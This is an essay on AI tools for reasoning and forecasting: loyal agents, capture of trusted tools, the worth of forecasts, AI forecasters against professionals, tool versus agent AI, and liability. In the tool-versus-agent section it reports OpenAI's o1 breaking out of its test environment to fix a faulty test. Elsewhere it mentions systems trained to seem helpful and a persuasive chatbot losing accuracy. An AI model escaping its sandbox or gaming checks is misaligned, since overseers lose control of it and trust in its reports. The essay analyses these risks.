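Aguirre's 2020 paper presents a slightly more optimistic view of the market than Keep the Future Human does. It describes loyalty as a possible selling point but concludes that competition probably won't be enough, because consumers have often chosen speed, convenience and a low price over things like privacy.

Greenwood's survey of consumer terms fits that prediction, and paying for a better plan generally doesn't change the terms. But he also found firms that accept duties of loyalty. Companies that sell software to lawyers often agree to act as the law firm's confidential agent, within limits, because otherwise their customers could lose the legal privilege that protects clients' secrets. Elicit, which sells software that finds and interprets scientific papers, is another counterexample. A user who clicks on a result sees the quotation behind it. Most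 of its users ask traditional research questions, in fields such as biomedicine and pharmaceuticals.

In both cases a mistake does the customer serious harm, so the customer will pay for a tool that prevents one. Someone who checks a political claim before sharing it does all the work but gets only a tiny part of the benefit. Forethought's *Design Sketches* says the tools are most valuable when they reach a lot of people, but most people won't care enough to look for them. Aguirre's claim that markets won't produce such tools is therefore too broad, though it is more convincing for public tools than for professional ones. Some groups are trying to change the demand. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a meeting on how to create market pressure for loyal agents. *Loyal Agents* describes prototypes the organisation is developing with the Stanford Digital Economy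 Lab.

The Future of Life Foundation, an incubator Aguirre is involved in, funds some of the work that customers don't pay for. Its AI for Human Reasoning fellowship has supported many projects in this area, according to Elicit. Oly Sourbut, a researcher at the foundation, discusses the subject in the Future of Life Institute episode *How AI Can Help Humanity Reason Better*, which covers shared fact-checking, scenario planning and standards for honest AI.

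Such funders have limited money, so their choice of tools matters. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), by Lukas Finnveden, advises against building anything that richer companies will build better, or that more computing power will soon make obsolete. AI companies already have strong incentives to make agents more capable, for example. Finnveden would rather fund experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth when answers are hard to check. He is also keen on independent evaluators of AI truthfulness, and on a law against paying developers to make their AI favour the payer.

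Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* updates this argument for a time when AI does much of the research and programming. Anyone with enough computing power could then build these tools quickly. It would be harder to get people to trust the right ones, and to know whether a tool leads towards the truth on questions where nobody can easily check the answer. This would be a reason to shift funding from writing the software towards testing it.

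### Capture and entrenched error

People have an incentive to seek control of a tool that others trust to tell them what is true. Forethought calls one danger "trust lock-in", in which people adopt a tool because others trust it, and trust it because others have adopted it. An early tool could therefore keep its position after better ones appear, especially if its answers favor it over its rivals. Its makers might have a political agenda, but they might just as easily be trying to sell a mediocre product. Forethought considers this the main concern for tools that track misinformation.

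Another danger is that a tool could drift away from the truth without anybody noticing. Developers can check a weather forecast against the weather, but they can't check in the same way whether an explanation clarified a moral or political question or only felt satisfying. If they train a system on what users find helpful, they may get one that is good at seeming helpful. Hackenburg and colleagues found that selecting a chatbot's most persuasive replies made it less accurate, which is a small version of this problem.

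Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* argues that these effects reinforce themselves in both directions. People with good information can recognise better tools and improve them, while people with bad information are less able to tell what would help. It adds that a company could bias its AI unintentionally, by training it partly on profits without considering the effect on users' beliefs. It does not predict which direction will prevail. Provenance may have an advantage, because Forethought thinks a provenance trail is hard to fake.

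Checking each claim once for everybody is the cheapest way to run a provenance system, but it is also the most exposed to capture, because whoever controls the shared record can mislead all its readers at once. Forethought recommends tools that outsiders can audit, built by organisations whose incentives match the public's. It admits that such organisations rarely have the most money, and suggests that they could evaluate other people's tools instead. Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought suggests a more expensive approach, in which groups with different politics train their own truth-seeking AI systems and see how far the answers converge. Agreement between rivals' systems would be hard to dismiss as one side's propaganda, although the systems could still make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same data.

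## From forecasts to decisions

Aguirre learned from running Metaculus that an accurate forecast does little by itself. In an interview released in February 2025, Filan asked him how much the site had helped FLI, and he replied "surprisingly little".

### What a number is worth

Aguirre said that once people have defined a question so carefully that everyone agrees what would count as a yes, it barely matters whether the forecast is 70% or 80%. The difference might matter to a hedge fund, but it would change hardly any other decision. He puts more value on the earlier work of deciding what the choice is, what someone would need to know to make it well, and which events would settle the matter. For instance, a foundation that fears AI-designed viruses might consider paying for a system to screen synthetic DNA orders. It would have to ask how many suppliers already screen orders and whether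 a law will soon force the rest to. It may find, before anyone makes a forecast, that its money matters only if the law fails.

The forecasts also seldom surprised him. He could think of very few cases in which he had expected something to be 90% likely and Metaculus put it at 10%. One exception was the war in Ukraine, which Metaculus forecasters thought much more likely than most people did. Aguirre believes a few people left the country because of the forecast. He thinks AI safety researchers plan differently if Metaculus forecasts AGI for 2030 rather than 2035. He also thinks people underrate the difference between a 1% and a 10% chance.

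A calculation with made-up figures (not Aguirre's) shows how far he is right. Suppose protection against an event costs *C* and prevents a loss of 100. If the event has probability *p*, going without protection costs 100*p* on average, so protection is worth buying when *p* is more than *C*/100.

| Cost of protection | True probability | Forecast | What someone who trusts the forecast does | Average cost of the mistake |
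|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 80% | 70% | Waits | 80 − 75 = 5 |
| 20 | 90% | 10% | Waits | 90 − 20 = 70 |

A wrong forecast does harm only if *C*/100 lies between the forecast and the true probability. If protection costs 50, for example, someone would buy it whether the forecast was 70% or 80%. If *C* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the average cost of an error is 50 times the square of the gap between the forecast and the true probability, which is 0.5 for a gap of 10 percentage points and 32 for a gap of 80. Small errors therefore matter little in a single decision, but they add up for an insurer or hedge fund that makes thousands of decisions.

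The same formula implies that mistaking 10% for 1% matters even less than mistaking 80% for 70%. Aguirre's exception makes sense because the costs of real precautions aren't spread evenly. Many precautions, such as insurance and smoke alarms, cost a few per cent of the loss they guard against, but few cost three-quarters of it.

By July 2025 Aguirre had found another use for forecasts. He told Clearer Thinking that Metaculus works best as an authoritative aggregator, "a little bit of a Wikipedia of the future". People who disagree about AI can start from the same forecast even if nobody knows how accurate it will be. Using forecasts this way helps build shared understanding more than it helps with any particular decision.

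### Two missing pieces

In the same interview, Aguirre gave two reasons forecasting sites had not become as useful as people once hoped. One is that Metaculus helps people make predictions, but no comparable tool helps them set goals, compare options and work out which predictions they need. The other is that decisions often require many very specific forecasts at once, while a question on Metaculus takes days to attract answers and often doesn't quite match what the person wanted to know.

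He expected AI to supply the second piece. He thought forecasting services run entirely by AI would be about as accurate as Metaculus "if not now, very soon", would answer any well-posed question instantly, and would replace what Metaculus does now. But he doubted they could do much better than Metaculus on complicated questions.

Metaculus tests AI forecasters in a series of tournaments called FutureEval, in which a team of the ten best bots faces ten professional forecasters. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score then compares how much probability each team gave to what actually happened. In the logarithmic form that Metaculus uses, the bots' score is

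100 × ln(*b*/*h*),

where *b* is the probability that the bots gave to the actual outcome and *h* is the probability that the humans gave it. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score favours the humans. If the bots gave the outcome 57% and the professionals 70%, the bots would score about −20.

That was roughly the average gap in the second quarter of 2025, when the bot team scored −20.03 over 93 questions. In spring 2026 it scored −1.25, according to Metaculus. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions that season, but many of the bots' wins were larger. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26, which is like giving the outcome 69.8% where the professionals gave it 70%. A gap this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08,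 so the result depends on picking good bots.

The Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, shows the same trend. An AI system from the start-up Preseen came third in the spring of 2026, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, who works with the company. In September AI systems finished first and second, and AFP reported that no AI had won before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced a similar result in July on a separate test. (Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.)

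Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. The company, which sells superforecasters' services, has not found that language models match them in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. It also cites professional forecasters' large leads over AI on Metaculus, but those leads have since disappeared. Its better objection is that Metaculus tournaments use short-term questions. The spring questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, all resolved within months. A government planning a power station needs forecasts for decades ahead, and not enough time has passed to score AI on those.

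Aguirre's prediction about timing therefore held up well on short-term questions. His doubt that bots would go much further is harder to judge. The scores barely changed between spring and summer, which is consistent with a ceiling near the best human level, but two seasons are too few to tell a ceiling from a pause. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes results in which the professionals were well ahead of the Community Prediction. Bots that match the professionals have therefore probably passed the crowd forecast that Aguirre thought would be hard to beat.

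Metaculus has made less visible progress on the other missing piece. Aguirre said in 2025 that the company was thinking about how to get from good predictions to good decisions. It now offers organisations forecasting tournaments, private versions of its site and the use of its professional forecasters. These services help with poorly matched questions by letting clients ask about their own concerns, but clients still have to work out their own goals and options.

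### Forecasting the effects of a choice

A decision-maker needs to know what will happen *if* she does one thing rather than another. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. Researchers there expect AI to improve gradually and are preparing a new test.

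Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a severe storm hits a town in one year out of ten. The council evacuates the town in 90% of severe storm years and, through false alarms, in 5% of other years. People die in 40% of severe storms with an evacuation and in 80% without one, and nobody dies in other years. A forecaster who knows all this would correctly forecast about a 27% chance of deaths if the council evacuates and about a 1% chance if it doesn't. A mayor comparing these figures would conclude that evacuation kills people, although it halves the chance of deaths in a severe storm. Deaths are more likely in years with an evacuation because the council evacuates when it expects a severe storm.

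The remedy is to compare cases that differ only in the decision. Alexander explains that an AI forecaster could do this by splitting a question into a separate one for each combination of important circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which are far too many for a human team, but a computer could handle them with more computing. The institute is testing this approach in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

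The forecasts that Aguirre says matter most to AI safety may also be unreliable. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of that year, and AI has since solved one. People may therefore trust a shared forecast of when AGI will arrive more than they should.

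### Whether an adviser stays a tool

A decision-support system would go further than a forecaster by comparing the options and recommending one. Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of tool AI, described the small difference between such a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the tool shows the result to a person, while the agent takes the action itself.

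In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that people will keep choosing agent AIs over tool AIs. One reason is speed. If human review takes up half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the pace, and a competitor who drops the review will win. Review can also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, human players once improved the results by choosing among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

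Gwern's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to only answer. It can also decide what to look up, which data to learn from and how long to think. The bot that won Metaculus' spring tournament works partly this way. According to its maker, it runs several kinds of research at once and takes screenshots of web pages before forecasting. But its output is still a probability, so an AI system can act with some freedom while it researches and leave the decision to a person. Gwern's argument is stronger for tasks like high-frequency trading, where the user wants the system to act and has no time to approve each action.

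*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds that training an AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven, whatever its makers intend. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. If the supplement is right, keeping a person in charge of the final step wouldn't be enough to keep a very capable AI adviser a tool.

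Aguirre concedes much of this. He told Clearer Thinking that the market mostly pushes companies towards AI that is general, capable and autonomous, although the cost of energy and computing favours smaller models for some jobs. The shopping agents already on sale support his view of the market. He also allowed that some abilities may come only with generality, since a program that writes good poems could probably write essays too. He concedes that a capable and general system may be easy to make autonomous, so the most useful general adviser would take little work to turn into an agent.

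Aguirre disagrees with Gwern about whether the slowness of human review is a defect. A system that repeatedly needs instructions from a person has to work at that person's speed, and he thinks this helps make control possible. Nobody could follow an autonomous system that worked 50 times faster than people do.

### Relying on advice that nobody can check

A tool that only gives advice can still end up making the decision. Gwern notes that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers, and that a summary can leave out a plan's main drawback. Aguirre shares this fear, and told Filan that people could lose much of their power to decide by handing one choice after another to a network of AI systems. The instant forecasts he hopes for would make it easier to hand over those choices.

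*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks and tended to occur when the AI was better than the person. Some participants may have followed bad advice and others may have overruled good advice, but the averages don't separate the two.

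Deferring to a better forecaster can be sensible. Aguirre says almost anyone who tries will find that Metaculus predicts better than they do. But in the example of paying for protection, the forecaster supplies only the probability, *p*. The person knows what protection would cost her and how bad the loss would be, so she can use *p* to weigh the two herself. An adviser that just told her to wait would make that decision for her, based on assumptions she couldn't see.

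Forecasts are also easier to check than most advice. A user who can't judge one forecast can look at how thousands of earlier ones turned out. This check is much weaker for recommendations, because people see only what followed from the option someone chose. If the mayor evacuates the town and nobody dies, she never learns what would have happened if everyone had stayed.

### Liability and limits on computing power

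Aguirre wants the law to change what is profitable. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he proposed strict liability for AI that is capable, general and autonomous. The developer of such a system would pay for the harm it caused, even if the developer had taken reasonable care. Systems with only one or two of these properties could qualify for a "safe harbour", where the developer would pay only if it had been negligent.

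Suppose that an agent would earn its developer 10 more than a tool would, but is one percentage point more likely to cause damage of 2,000, which adds 20 to the expected damage. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer pays none of this and builds the agent. Under strict liability, it builds the tool because it expects to pay the full 20. Strict liability therefore counters Gwern's economic argument without banning agents, and a developer could still build one whose benefits outweighed its risks. It works only if courts can trace the damage and the developer can afford to pay.

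Aguirre sees limits on computing power as a backstop against superintelligence. He calls them a "blunt instrument", but governments can measure and audit computing power, and can write limits into a treaty without arguing over what "autonomous" means. He thinks the United States and China would both have to be convinced that superintelligence is uncontrollable. The limits would do little about ordinary agents, which can run on fairly small models.

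Neither measure deals well with over-reliance. An AI adviser that never acts would have low autonomy, so its developer would probably qualify for the safe harbour. A user who follows its bad advice has made the decision herself and may struggle to show that anyone else was at fault. Aguirre's condition that people make the key decisions addresses the problem more directly, but someone who approves every recommendation meets it only formally.

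### Designing for collaboration

In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) also prefer AI that strengthens people, but on economic and technical grounds. They reject the idea that AI naturally leads to full automation, and think researchers neglect the problems of AI working alongside people. Aguirre relies on law to hold companies back from pursuing autonomous AI, whereas Unger and Narayanan do not object to agents as such and propose to redirect development from the bottom up, through the market. They report that a small but growing number of businesses are coming to share this view after disappointing attempts at automation.

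Part of their plan addresses advice that people can't check. They want "white box agents", which show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work, so that a person can step in before the work is finished. They compare this with programming, where engineers can work with AI because it writes source code that they can read and change. If it produced only finished programs in machine code, it would replace engineers rather than help them.

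Metaculus' in-house bots already do a little of this. They are instructed to write down how much time remains, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way each outcome could come about before they give a probability. A reader can then object to a particular assumption instead of accepting or rejecting the number. However, the written reasons may not be what produced the forecast, and reading them takes time. Unger and Narayanan also want agents fast enough for real conversation, which would reduce waiting, but people would still need as much time to think.

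White box agents would need to learn from records of how people do their work, including drafts and revisions. Programmers have published such records in huge numbers, but lawyers, doctors and many scientists have not. Unger and Narayanan write that companies are now rushing to collect these records, often to automate the work.
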